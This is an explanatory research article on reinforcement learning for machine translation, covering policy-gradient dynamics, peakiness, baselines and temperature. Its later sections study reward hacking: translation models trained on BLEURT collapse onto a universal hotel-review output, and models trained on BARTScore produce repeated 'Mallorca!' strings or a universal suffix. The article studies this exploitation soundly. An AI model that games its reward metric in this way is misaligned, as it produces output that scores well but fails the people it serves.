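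A token $k$ therefore gains when the policy samples it, which happens with probability $p_k$, and loses a little whenever the policy samples anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_k] = \eta\Big[p_k\,r_k(1-p_k) - p_k\sum_{i\neq k}p_i\,r_i\Big] = \eta\,p_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

Here $\bar r=\sum_i p_i r_i$ is the policy's average reward. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives the same expression for the updates used in current language models. The last factor shows whether the token is better than average. The factor $p_k$ is how often the policy samples the token, so the product is tiny for a rare token, however good it is.

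In the simulation, the average reward is close to 1 once the ten favored tokens hold nearly all the probability, so the target's advantage over the average is also about 1. Its logit therefore rises by about $\eta p$ per step. Raising the logit by 1, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, takes roughly $1/(\eta p)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps for a token with a probability of 0.001 and 1,000,000 for one with a probability of 0.00001.

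The climb speeds up as the token becomes more common. If nothing else changes, its probability grows approximately as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta p^2, \qquad p(t)=\frac{p_0}{1-\eta p_0 t}$$

so $1/(\eta p_0)$ is also the rough time for the whole climb from a low starting value $p_0$ to a large share of the probability. Almost all of the increase comes at the end. A token that starts at 0.001 is still only at 0.002 after 5,000 steps and at 0.01 after 9,000.

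This estimate is simplified. It ignores chance by following the average update, treats the average reward as fixed at 1, holds the other logits constant, and assumes plain gradient steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak agreement between a theory built on such steps and the entropy changes in actual training, and attributed this to the more complicated optimizers used in practice. The estimate's learning rate also isn't comparable to that of a whole network, where one change to the shared weights moves many logits at once.

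The estimate is too optimistic even within the simulation. By the same rule, a target with a probability of 0.01 would need only 1,000 steps, yet targets in third and fourth place failed to reach first place in 100,000. When the model is nearly certain of its first choice, even the third token may be very rare. A second obstacle is that the probabilities of the favored tokens grow first.

Suppose one safe token has a probability of 0.799 and a reward of 1, the target has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 2, and thousands of worthless tokens share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is about 0.8, so the safe token and the target are both better than average. The safe token's logit rises by about 0.016 per step and the target's by only 0.00012, so the target's probability falls by a little over 1% in the first step even though its logit rises. If the updates follow their averages, the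 worthless tokens' combined probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in about 500 steps, and the target's falls to about 0.0001. From there, the rule of thumb gives 100,000 steps instead of 10,000.

### The peakiness effect

Choshen and colleagues called this concentration of probability on already likely tokens the peakiness effect. In the simulation with three reward levels, the average entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, leaving the policy with practically one choice. Most of the concentration happened in the first few hundred steps, usually before anything else had visibly changed.

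In the example with the safe token, the reward itself favors concentration, because the common tokens get a higher reward than the worthless ones. To test whether the effect would appear without that difference, the group gave every token a reward of 1 and applied a single step to each of 10,000 starting distributions. The combined probability of the ten most likely tokens rose far more often than it fell.

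That result looks impossible at first. With a constant reward, $r_k-\bar r$ is zero for every token, so the average update is zero too. An example with two tokens resolves the puzzle. Let the tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a constant reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Token the policy samples | How often | Change in the gap between the logits | Likely token's probability afterwards | Change in entropy |
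|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token | 9 in 10 | +0.02 | 0.902 | −0.004 |
| Unlikely token | 1 in 10 | −0.18 | 0.883 | +0.037 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.900 | close to 0 |

When the policy samples the likely token, that token's logit rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01 and the other's falls by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the gap widens by 0.02. When it samples the unlikely token, each logit moves by 0.09 and the gap narrows by 0.18. The policy samples the likely token nine times as often, so the gap doesn't change on average, but the typical step makes the distribution peakier.

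The difference matters because real training samples only a handful of times from any one context (a source sentence plus the words written so far). In the example, ten samples in a row have a 38% chance of all being the likely token, in which case its probability ends at 0.915. Over a long run, the gap wanders at random. It moves most slowly where one token has nearly all the probability, so a policy that drifts there tends to stay for a long time.

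The group also found that the average entropy of the 10,000 distributions fell from 2.9 to 2.85 after one step with the constant reward. The typical step can't explain this fall. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. They proved that, to a first approximation, these effects cancel when the policy samples from its own distribution and every sample gets equal weight. The fall must then come from the finite size of the steps or from chance.

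Many training programs clip gradients, meaning they shrink any update above a set size. This can also upset the balance between frequent small steps and rare large ones. In the two-token example, capping changes in the gap at 0.1 would make the average change 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 in favor of the likely token, instead of zero. Choshen and colleagues advise against clipping with REINFORCE because it violates the method's assumptions, and they clipped gradients only in the ordinary training that came before.

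### Baselines and early commitment

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the typical training step but not the average step. In the two-token example, a baseline of 1 cancels the reward exactly, so the probabilities don't change. A baseline of 2 reverses every step, so the likely token's probability falls nine times in ten and rises a lot one time in ten. BLEU is never negative, so training on it without a baseline raises the probability of every token the policy samples, except where the score is zero.

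*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect in small problems where a policy repeatedly chooses among a few actions. Most researchers had thought of a baseline as a way to reduce noise in the updates. To separate this effect from noise reduction, the paper compared pairs of baselines, one high and one low, that produced exactly the same amount of noise.

One problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with a strong preference for the worst. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single action, which for some was the second best. The group called this committal behavior. A low baseline makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever action it has just taken.

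These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. This removes the small factor $p_k$ that slows REINFORCE down, but it also makes unlucky samples more harmful. In a second problem, with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, 5% to 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worthless action, and the share was higher with larger steps. The group proved that with ordinary policy gradient, the policy in this problem eventually favors the better action, but in their experiments it could still stay near the worse one for a long time.

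*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that a baseline equal to the policy's average reward lets natural policy gradient reach the best action. The baseline helps by making each update less aggressive. It can't be helping by reducing noise, because the noise is unbounded with or without it.

Work on current language models suggests the same, although it concerns mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that entropy is easier to lose than to regain, because a policy samples its likely tokens more often. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems and varied the balance between rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, entropy fell faster when they weakened the penalties,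 and REINFORCE with only positive rewards has no penalties.

This theory makes the constant-reward result less surprising. A reward that is the same for every output can still change a policy, typically by making outputs that were already likely even more likely.

### The translation experiment

For the full experiment, Choshen and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with six layers for reading the source and six for writing the translation. They first trained it in the ordinary way on German–English text, then with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE training took about seven days on four graphics cards, as long as the ordinary training.

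Each token received its own reward, which gave the model more information than a single score per sentence would have. To compute it, the program sampled 20 completions of the sentence from that token onward and averaged their BLEU scores against the reference. The group chose the learning rate and the baseline by BLEU on a development set, and stopped training when that score had not improved for ten evaluations in a row.

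As in the simulation, the distributions became peakier and the gains stayed near the top of the ranking. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. The reference token ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. Some tokens may have risen from below the thousandth place to between the tenth and the thousandth, but their probabilities there are too low to affect the output.

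This limits how much the method can repair. Before training, the model failed to rank the reference token first in about a third of contexts. In about half of those, or about one context in six overall, the token wasn't in the top three either. If training worked as it did in the simulation, it had almost no chance of promoting these tokens.

A ceiling of this kind is consistent with the small gain, but it doesn't prove that BLEU produced the gain. The group needed the constant-reward run to test that.

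### Did the reward do the work?

The constant reward raised BLEU by 0.41 points, compared with 0.42 for the BLEU reward, and changed the ranks of the reference tokens in a similar way. Several other reward functions led to scores between 30.73 and 30.84. The improvement was small but stable across repeated runs and different starting models, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain it.

Choshen and colleagues take the constant-reward result as one of four reasons to doubt that the BLEU reward caused the improvement. Another is that the model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant from the BLEU reward to make its average zero. In theory, this doesn't change the average update, and in their simulation it sped up learning. The failure is what one would expect if the improvement came from raising the probability of whatever the policy sampled. But centering rewards on zero also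 makes updates smaller, which could explain the failure because the results were sensitive to step size. When the group raised the learning rate tenfold, early stopping ended the run with the model unchanged.

They also point out that the trained model was peakier, and that peakier models tend to score better. Caccia and colleagues had reported in 2018 that sharpening a language model's distribution could match the gains from a more elaborate training method. The effect of sharpening on a translation depends on how the program picks its output. A program that always takes the most probable next token produces the same sentence after a uniform sharpening, because the ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Beam search compares partial sentences, so sharpening can change which ones it keeps.

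Their remaining reason is the simulation, in which training converged only under the easiest conditions. This is weaker evidence about the translation model because the simulation gives each context its own logits, whereas a network uses the same weights for all contexts and can apply what it learns from one sentence to another.

The constant-reward run is the most direct evidence of the four, but it does not fully exclude BLEU. Although the updates don't use BLEU, the BLEU score on the development set still determines when training stops. If the weights drift at random and the procedure keeps the best-scoring version, some information about BLEU enters through that choice. In any case, sharpening alone cannot explain the result, because it would not have changed the ranks of the reference tokens. The group claims only that improvements may come partly from effects unrelated to the reward.

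*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes even that, because BLEU gains in its runs did not depend on peakiness. Researchers have since tried a similar control on large language models, using random rewards.

### Minimum risk training

Many of the translation results that seemed to show the value of reinforcement learning used MRT rather than REINFORCE, but Choshen and colleagues proved that MRT does not maximize the expected reward. Each update improves the average reward only within a small random set of candidates, and the average of many such updates need not raise the expected reward over all outputs. More updates don't correct the error. In the group's counterexample, MRT settles on the wrong value however small its steps are.

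This flaw made little difference in the simulation. Much like REINFORCE, MRT moved a target from second place to first but struggled when the target started in third place or lower. MRT produced only a small peakiness effect because, according to the group, tokens outside the sampled set don't lose probability when a token inside it gains.

If every candidate earns the same reward, the average that MRT computes within the set equals that reward however the probabilities shift. The gradient is then exactly zero at every step, not just on average, so a constant reward would leave an MRT model unchanged. The group's explanation for the REINFORCE gain therefore can't account for gains from MRT in the same way.

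### From missing improvement to missing exploitation

The experiment tested whether training improved the model, and mostly it didn't. The translation researcher Jindřich Libovický read the result that way in *Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for NMT*, a January 2020 post on the blog Machine Translation Weekly. He wrote that he had always blamed the small gains on the difficulty of scoring sentences, but the paper suggested to him that even a better metric would probably not help much.

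The paper does not test whether training exploits the metric. It reports only BLEU scores, with no human judgments or held-out metric, so the results would not show whether part of the gain came from a loophole, such as slightly shorter sentences.

The formula for the average update contains a token's probability and its reward, but no measure of its real quality. If the policy almost never samples a token, the reward barely changes its probability, whether the token is an excellent word or nonsense that BLEU happens to score highly. So if training can't raise a good word from fifth place, it shouldn't be able to raise a bad word with a high BLEU score either.

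The policy is even less likely to write a scrambled sentence, because that usually takes several unlikely tokens in a row. If four of them have a probability of 0.01 each, the policy writes the combination once in a hundred million attempts. If a partly scrambled sentence scores no better than the normal one, the reward doesn't move the policy towards the full scramble.

The inference is weakest when extended from one token in one context to a habit that a network can apply everywhere. The best next word differs from sentence to sentence, so learning it in one place helps only a little in another. But some loopholes, such as stopping a little early or adding a stock phrase, are the same in every sentence. A habit that turns up once in a thousand tokens would occur about 100 times in an epoch of 100,000 tokens and 3,000 times in 30 epochs, and each occurrence adjusts the same shared weights.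 A method too weak to find many better words might still be strong enough to learn such a habit.

A loophole can also be fairly likely from the start. If the model already gives a reasonable probability to ending the sentence one phrase early, the policy will sample that choice often, and the formula predicts that the policy will learn it quickly. In the simulation, training worked when the rewarded token started in second place, and this also applies to bad tokens.

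The inference is safer for BLEU because its worst loopholes depend on the reference translation, which the model doesn't see, so the model can't learn them as general habits. But then the hidden reference alone may explain what the group observed. The translation experiment can't distinguish this explanation from weak optimization or sampling near the initial model, since each would produce the same results. Early stopping also kept the model close to its starting point.

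The simulation separates these explanations better. It has no hidden reference, because the same token always earns the same reward, and it has no KL penalty or early stopping. The policy still failed to find the rewarded token when that token started out rare. Sampling from a peaked distribution is therefore enough to keep a policy from finding a reward, at least when nothing learned in one context carries over to another.

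In a later study from the same university, *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) suspected that large vocabularies were holding reinforcement learning back. They tried a smaller one, which made it easier for what the model learned to carry over. They trained on BLEU with a mixture of MRT and the ordinary loss, for translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish. Reinforcement learning added an average of 0.3 BLEU points with a normal vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and 1.2 points with a vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces, although the small-vocabulary models still had lower scores overall. The small vocabulary also helped training move reference tokens up from lower ranks.

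They then kept a full-sized vocabulary and changed the network's last layer, which holds an embedding (a list of numbers) for each token. They used embeddings from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, and held them fixed. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings in BERT, so an update for one word also affects similar words. Reinforcement learning now improved the starting model by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.2 for the standard network, and it again promoted tokens from further down the ranking.

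Two professional translators rated the results from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the content of the reference. The system with BERT's embeddings scored higher than the standard reinforcement-learning system in all four languages. Some of that advantage comes from the embeddings themselves, which had improved the model before reinforcement learning began. The ordinary loss also tied training to human text throughout. Still, training on BLEU reached tokens it had previously missed, and the translations people read were better, with no sign of nonsense that scored well.

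## The same experiment with more exploration and a new domain

The original constant-reward experiment applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of text that the model had already learned from. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer kept the constant-reward control, varied how widely the policy explored, and added a model that had to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text. Training on BLEU again brought little improvement on familiar text, but it raised BLEU by up to 6.7 points on unfamiliar text, where the constant reward brought no improvement.

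### Two starting points

Both initial models translated German into English. Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained one on about 159,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, a collection of transcribed talks, and the other on 3.9 million pairs from WMT15, which is mostly parliamentary proceedings, web text and news. They then trained both models on the talks with reinforcement learning. The first model had already seen these sentences with their translations, while the talks were a new domain for the second.

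For each source sentence, the policy sampled one translation, and the translation's BLEU score was the reward for each of its tokens. The references were used only to compute rewards. The update rule had no KL penalty or ordinary training loss, so nothing in it tied the policy to the initial model. The researchers also ran MRT with five sampled candidates per sentence, not including the reference. They ran every configuration three times.

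The two cases differed in more than domain. The WMT15 model had layers half as wide, and its policy-gradient runs used a learning rate ten times higher (0.0001 versus 0.00001). Comparing runs that start from the same initial model is therefore safer than comparing runs between the two cases.

### What temperature does to an update

The first control on exploration is the sampling temperature $\tau$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

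$$P_\tau(i)=\frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. In the earlier toy case, "start", "resume" and "begin" had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A temperature of 1.2 changes these to 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, and a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. The change is proportionally larger for rare tokens. If a token is a thousand times less likely than the favorite, a temperature of 1.2 makes it only about 320 times less likely, and a temperature of 0.8 makes it about 5,600 times less likely. Training can reinforce only the tokens that the policy samples, so a higher temperature should shorten the early period when a good but rare token gains probability slowly.

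Temperature can also act on peakiness directly. Suppose the program samples with the tempered probabilities $q$ but computes the update from the ordinary probabilities $p$. The average change in a token's logit is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_k]=\eta\Big(q_k r_k-p_k\sum_i q_i r_i\Big)$$

With a constant reward of 1, this reduces to $\eta(q_k-p_k)$. The favorite then gains on average at a temperature of 0.8, even though the reward carries no information, and loses at 1.2. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's runs, the policy did become peakier with cooler sampling and less peaky with warmer sampling.

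### What a baseline does to an update

Without a baseline, the update makes even a terrible translation slightly more likely. Suppose the policy samples "start" and the finished sentence scores only 0.1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of "start" from 0.60 to 0.62. With a baseline of 0.3, the same sample has an effective reward of −0.2, so the logit of "start" falls by 0.08, while the logits of "resume" and "begin" rise by 0.06 and 0.02. The probabilities of "start", "resume" and "begin" become 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10.

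A negative reward therefore lets the policy learn from a bad sample without having seen a good one. Most of the probability that "start" loses goes to the alternative that was already more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect in language models that solve mathematics problems. Training only on penalties for wrong answers kept entropy close to its initial level, while training only on rewards for right answers made it drop quickly. One model trained only on penalties solved 94.0% of a standard test set on the first try, about the same as when it was trained with GRPO, which uses both. Zhu and colleagues concluded that penalties refine what a model already knows and do not introduce new behavior. If that carries over to translation, negative rewards help a policy stop producing common bad outputs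 but do little to help it reach a strange output that it almost never samples.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer tried two ways of producing negative rewards. One subtracted a running average of past rewards. The other rescaled the rewards in each batch so that the worst translation got −0.5 and the best got 0.5. MRT does something similar, because a candidate gains weight only if it scores above the average of its set.

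### Small gains on familiar text

The table gives BLEU on the talks with a beam size of 5. The peakiness columns show the relative change in the average probability of the most likely token.

| Training | Familiar text: BLEU | Peakiness | New domain: BLEU | Peakiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| Policy gradient on BLEU | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
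| Same, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | +17% | 21.58 | +79% |
| Same, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | +30% | 23.82 | +95% |
| Rescaled rewards | 34.30 | +24% | 23.50 | +88% |
| Running-average baseline | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| Baseline, temperature 1.05 | 34.51 | +28% | 24.53 | +94% |
| Baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | +30% | 24.86 | +95% |
| MRT | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 29.38 | +25% |

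On familiar text, the best policy-gradient runs gained 0.39 points and MRT gained 0.56. The constant reward gained 0.01, compared with the 0.41 that Choshen and colleagues found. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the earlier surprising result arose because there was so little to gain. That explains why the BLEU reward did poorly in 2019, but not why the constant reward did well. The two experiments used different data, models and training settings, and nobody has isolated the cause of the discrepancy.

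The two studies also got different results with baselines. Choshen and colleagues' model stopped learning when they centered its rewards on zero, whereas a running-average baseline improved Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results from both starting points. One would expect Kiegeland and Kreutzer's result from Chung and colleagues' work on committal behavior.

Earlier work had also usually found small gains on familiar text. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained large Transformers on BLEU for three translation tasks in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* and gained 0.2 to 0.4 points. Random sampling beat beam search by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points during training, which they attribute to the greater variety of the samples. A learned baseline, in the form of a small network that predicted the reward, made no difference. They explained that the model's probability is so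 concentrated that a single sample already represents it well. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found no gain from a learned baseline, only from the simple running average.

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments lends some support to the suspicion that the gains don't always come from outside information. They had the initial model translate 4 million untranslated Chinese sentences by beam search and used its output as the references. Training on BLEU against these references raised the test score from 24.29 to 25.22, compared with 25.04 for human references on the original training data. The reward in the machine-reference run measured only how closely a random sample matched the model's own beam-search translation. However, the new source sentences may have contributed to the gain, and both runs included the ordinary training loss in the objective.

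### Large gains in a new domain

The WMT15 model started at 20.35 on the talks and had far more room to improve. The best policy-gradient run reached 24.86, MRT reached 27.08, and supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the references, reached 29.38. Policy gradient closed half of the gap to fine-tuning and MRT closed three-quarters of it, although neither method showed the model a reference.

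Earlier studies had shown the same pattern. *RL in NMT*, a personal blog post from Heidelberg University about Wu and colleagues' study, noted that researchers had reported large gains mainly when the initial model had not learned the test domain or when they combined the reward with ordinary training.

With the constant reward, all three runs scored exactly the same as the initial model. The development score never rose, so the reported score is probably the initial model's, kept because nothing later improved on it. Continued training with the constant reward made the translations worse, but a learning rate ten times lower avoided this and raised the score by an average of 0.09 points. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations as if they were references, also left the score at 20.35, and gained 0.1 points at the lower rate. Exposure to the new German sentences was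 therefore not enough to produce a larger gain.

### Why sharpening cannot explain the gains

With the constant reward, the policy became almost certain of its choices, but they were wrong more often. The average probability of the most likely token rose from about 0.45 to 0.97, more than in any other run, while the average probability of the reference token fell by 0.123. The reference token's probability rose by 0.095 under policy gradient on BLEU and by 0.126 under MRT.

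By contrast, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest gain in BLEU but one of the smallest increases in peakiness, 25%. A large increase in peakiness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

Among the runs rewarded with BLEU, the better ones tended to be peakier from both starting points, and MRT was both the best and the peakiest. The results on familiar text alone would make it hard to rule out sharpening as the cause of the gains. Rescaling the rewards left peakiness about the same and raised BLEU by 0.06 points, which is within the variation between runs. The main evidence against sharpening comes from the controls in the new domain. Most likely, a policy that learns from its reward also grows more certain, so certainty and improvement are correlated even though certainty doesn't cause the improvement.

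Greedy decoding gives separate evidence because it always takes the most probable next token, so uniform sharpening can't change its output. The best policy-gradient run on familiar text raised the greedy score from 33.49 to 34.37, more than twice the gain with beam search, and the best run in the new domain raised it from 19.74 to 24.41. Training must therefore have changed which tokens were most probable. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think exploration during training reduces how much beam search can improve the output afterwards.

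### Can low-ranked tokens rise?

Choshen and colleagues had concluded that policy gradient could hardly raise a correct token that started at a low rank. Kiegeland and Kreutzer compared the ranks of the reference tokens before and after training on familiar text and found that many had left the lowest ranks, so policy gradient can raise low-ranked tokens. More of them moved up at a higher temperature, and using a baseline also helped.

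However, a token that leaves the bottom of the ranking may still never reach the output. The run at temperature 1.2 gained only 0.03 BLEU points on familiar text. Improvements were larger in the new domain, but the analysis of ranks doesn't cover those results.

Yehudai and colleagues found a clearer shift in the ranks of reference tokens when they shrank the vocabulary to 1,000 word pieces. Of the first hundred ranks, 83 held fewer reference tokens after training, compared with 2 under a normal vocabulary. They also simulated a network with 4,000 actions, made up of 400 identical copies of each of ten choices. When the copies of each choice started with the same weights, an update for one copy also helped the other 399, and the policy learned faster even though those weights carried no information about which choice would be rewarded.

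This kind of sharing could also raise the rank of a bad token that BLEU happens to reward. It is no longer safe to assume that the model doesn't produce nonsense because training cannot reach low-ranked tokens at all.

### More random sampling is not simply better search

The highest temperature did worst in the new domain, where the model had most to discover and more exploration should have helped most if too little of it were the main obstacle. Without a baseline, BLEU was 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2, 22.62 at 1 and 23.82 at 0.8. With a baseline, the cooler of two settings was again slightly ahead. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model knowing the new text less well, so that it did better with less exploration.

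Simple arithmetic suggests how that could happen. If the policy picks an unsuitable word 2% of the time, 60% of its 25-word sentences will contain none. If a higher temperature doubles the rate to 4%, that share falls to 36%. A good rare word now appears more often, but usually in a sentence that also contains unsuitable words, and the sentence's single BLEU score can't separate the good choice from the bad ones. In an unfamiliar domain, the model's distribution is already flatter, so it takes less added randomness to produce variety.

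Guaranteed exploration would require far more random sampling. Chung and colleagues proved that, in their small problems, natural policy gradient finds the best action if every action keeps a large enough chance of being sampled. With 30,715 tokens, giving each one a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 would make about 31% of sampled words random, or seven or eight in a 25-word sentence.

MRT's lead may come more from better comparison than from wider search. A running average compares a translation with translations of other sentences, so a poor translation of an easy sentence can beat the average. MRT compares five translations of the same sentence. It also gets five rewards to policy gradient's one, and the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

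Recent work on language models has not settled on a best temperature either. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in training on programming problems. The lower temperatures gave worse results, the opposite of the translation result, although high temperatures could make training unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a temperature of 1.2 and found that it only delayed the loss of entropy. According to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025), the ranking of temperatures can reverse during a single run.

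### What the outputs would have to show

The new-domain runs are evidence against the claim that policy gradient is too weak to use its reward. With no KL penalty, it raised BLEU by more than four points, so it could probably also learn a simple habit that BLEU overrates. The runs are still consistent with the explanation based on sampling near the initial model, because the gains came from translations the policy could already produce, and sampling at a lower temperature helped.

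Kiegeland and Kreutzer were not looking for loopholes, and they measured the results only with BLEU. The rise in the reference tokens' probability suggests that much of the gain is real, since merely learning to exploit BLEU should not make a policy better at predicting human translations. Some of the gain could still come from exploiting BLEU. Length alone can change the score considerably. If the initial model's translations were 10% too short for the talks, correcting that would raise a score of 20.35 to about 22.7 with no change in the n-gram precisions. That correction would be a real improvement in fit, but shortening or padding translations beyond what the content needs would not. The study reports no output lengths.

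Supervised fine-tuning is a good comparison because it never optimizes BLEU. One could stop fine-tuning when the model's test score reaches 27.08, the score of the MRT model, and ask bilingual readers to blindly rate both models' translations of the same sentences. Equal ratings would mean that MRT reached its BLEU score without exploiting a loophole. If readers rated the MRT translations lower, part of the gain would come from a loophole, and the translations should show which one. They might end early, repeat stock phrases from the talks that have no counterpart in the German, or contain fragments that match the reference but appear in a broken order.

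## Training on six translation metrics with the same method

Kiegeland and Kreutzer varied the exploration and the domain but always used BLEU as the reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yiming Yan and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the metric. On English–German translation, training on BLEU brought no improvement. Training on the neural metric BLEURT produced a model that translated more than a third of the test sentences as one of two nearly identical hotel reviews.

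### One method, six metrics

Yan and colleagues trained models to translate between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, with 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs for each language pair. Every model was a standard Transformer-base. They first trained each model on human translations in the ordinary way, then applied MRT with 12 candidates from beam search for each source sentence. The objective had no KL penalty. From each run, they kept the version that scored highest on the metric it was trained to optimize.

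The six metrics work in different ways:

- BLEU counts word sequences shared with the reference.
- BERTScore also matches the output's tokens with the reference's, but it compares their embeddings in the language model BERT, so a synonym can earn credit.
- BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a pretrained text generator, assigns to a text. For translation into English, it combines the probability of the output given the reference with the reverse. For the other languages, the group used the probability of the output given the source, which needs no reference.
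- BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT takes the output and the reference, and COMET also takes the source. The group ran UniTE both with and without the source.

The table shows the English–German results. COMET scores can be negative, which is why they can fall by more than 100%.

| Metric in training | Updates until its peak | Change in that metric | BLEU at the peak | Change in COMET |
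|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 28.4 | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | 28.6 | +5% |
| COMET | 550 | +13% | 24.2 | +13% |
| UniTE without source | 400 | +19% | 19.4 | +3% |
| UniTE with source | 600 | +22% | 17.3 | −4% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15% | 0.0 | −435% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92% | 0.0 | −574% |

### The hotel review

The BLEURT-trained model gave its most common output for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences (23%) and its second most common for 386 (13%). The two outputs differ only in the capitalization of one letter. In German, they praise a hotel's location and its staff, who are helpful "if need be", and then praise both again. They include the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful".

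Many of the remaining outputs were repeats too. Across the test set, the human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, which is reached only when none repeats. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among fewer than 100 sentences.

BLEURT scores the hotel review at 0.90 when the reference is the letter "a", 0.87 when it is "123", and 0.83 when it is a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call a text like this review a universal adversarial translation. The policy can exploit the loophole without access to the reference, just as Jon and Bojar's genetic search could exploit COMET-QE without it.

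BARTScore had a cruder loophole. After the model was trained on it for German–English translation, its two most frequent outputs, which occurred 141 and 137 times, consisted of the word "Mallorca!" repeated. Yan and colleagues suggest that a metric built on generation probabilities favors text that is easy to generate. Repetition is an extreme case. Suppose a 40-token output starts with three surprising tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, and continues with repeats that BART predicts with a probability of 0.95. Its average log probability is −0.39. A normal translation whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.3 scores lower, at −1.20.

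When the group rewarded only the probability of the reference given the output, the model instead learned a universal suffix, a particular string it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

### How a search over twelve candidates got there

Beam search produces only outputs that are already likely under the model. The model gave phrases from hotel reviews some probability from the start, because its German–English training corpus contains many such reviews. The sentence "The room was clean and comfortable" recurs throughout the English side.

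Even so, a model translating a sentence about parliament would hardly list a hotel review among its 12 best candidates. The policy probably got there in stages. Within a candidate set, MRT changes the log probability of a candidate $y$ in proportion to

$$\alpha\,Q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $Q(y)$ is the candidate's share of the probability in the set, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score in the set. A candidate that BLEURT slightly overrates gains probability, and if beam search runs on the updated model, the next set can contain candidates that go slightly further in the same direction. The final text is full of fillers such as "grundsätzlich" ("basically") and "gegebenenfalls" ("if need be"), which fit into almost any German sentence. Perhaps the model learned to add those first and brought in the hotel later. That is a guess, which somebody could check by reading translations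 from the middle of the run.

The loophole is also easier to learn because it is universal. A phrase that raises BLEURT regardless of the source and reference is rewarded in every batch, and those updates all push the shared weights in the same direction. The best BLEURT score came after 5,750 updates, compared with 163,000 updates of ordinary training.

The other language directions show that reinforcement learning finds a loophole only if the model is likely enough to produce the text and the metric overrates that text in the target language. Common training text alone isn't enough. The German–English model learned from the English side of the same hotel reviews, yet training it on BLEURT lowered BLEU by only 0.4 points and raised COMET. None of the three models that translate into English collapsed under BLEURT, but BLEU dropped from 37.2 to 1.2 for translation into Chinese and from 28.7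 to 14.0 for translation into Finnish.

BARTScore had a loophole that training didn't find with one of the models. Training on BARTScore wrecked the German–English and Chinese–English models, but the Finnish–English model, trained on the same version of the metric, lost only 3 of its 38.1 BLEU points, and its BARTScore peaked after 550 updates. The Finnish–English training text came from parliamentary proceedings and European Union press releases, which presumably contain few strings of exclamations. If that is why training missed the loophole, the outcome depended on the starting model.

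### What the BLEU result can and cannot prove

Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU scores on validation data to choose the initial models, and MRT then trained those models further on text they had already learned from. Across the six directions, the largest improvement from training on BLEU was 0.3 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found only small gains in that situation.

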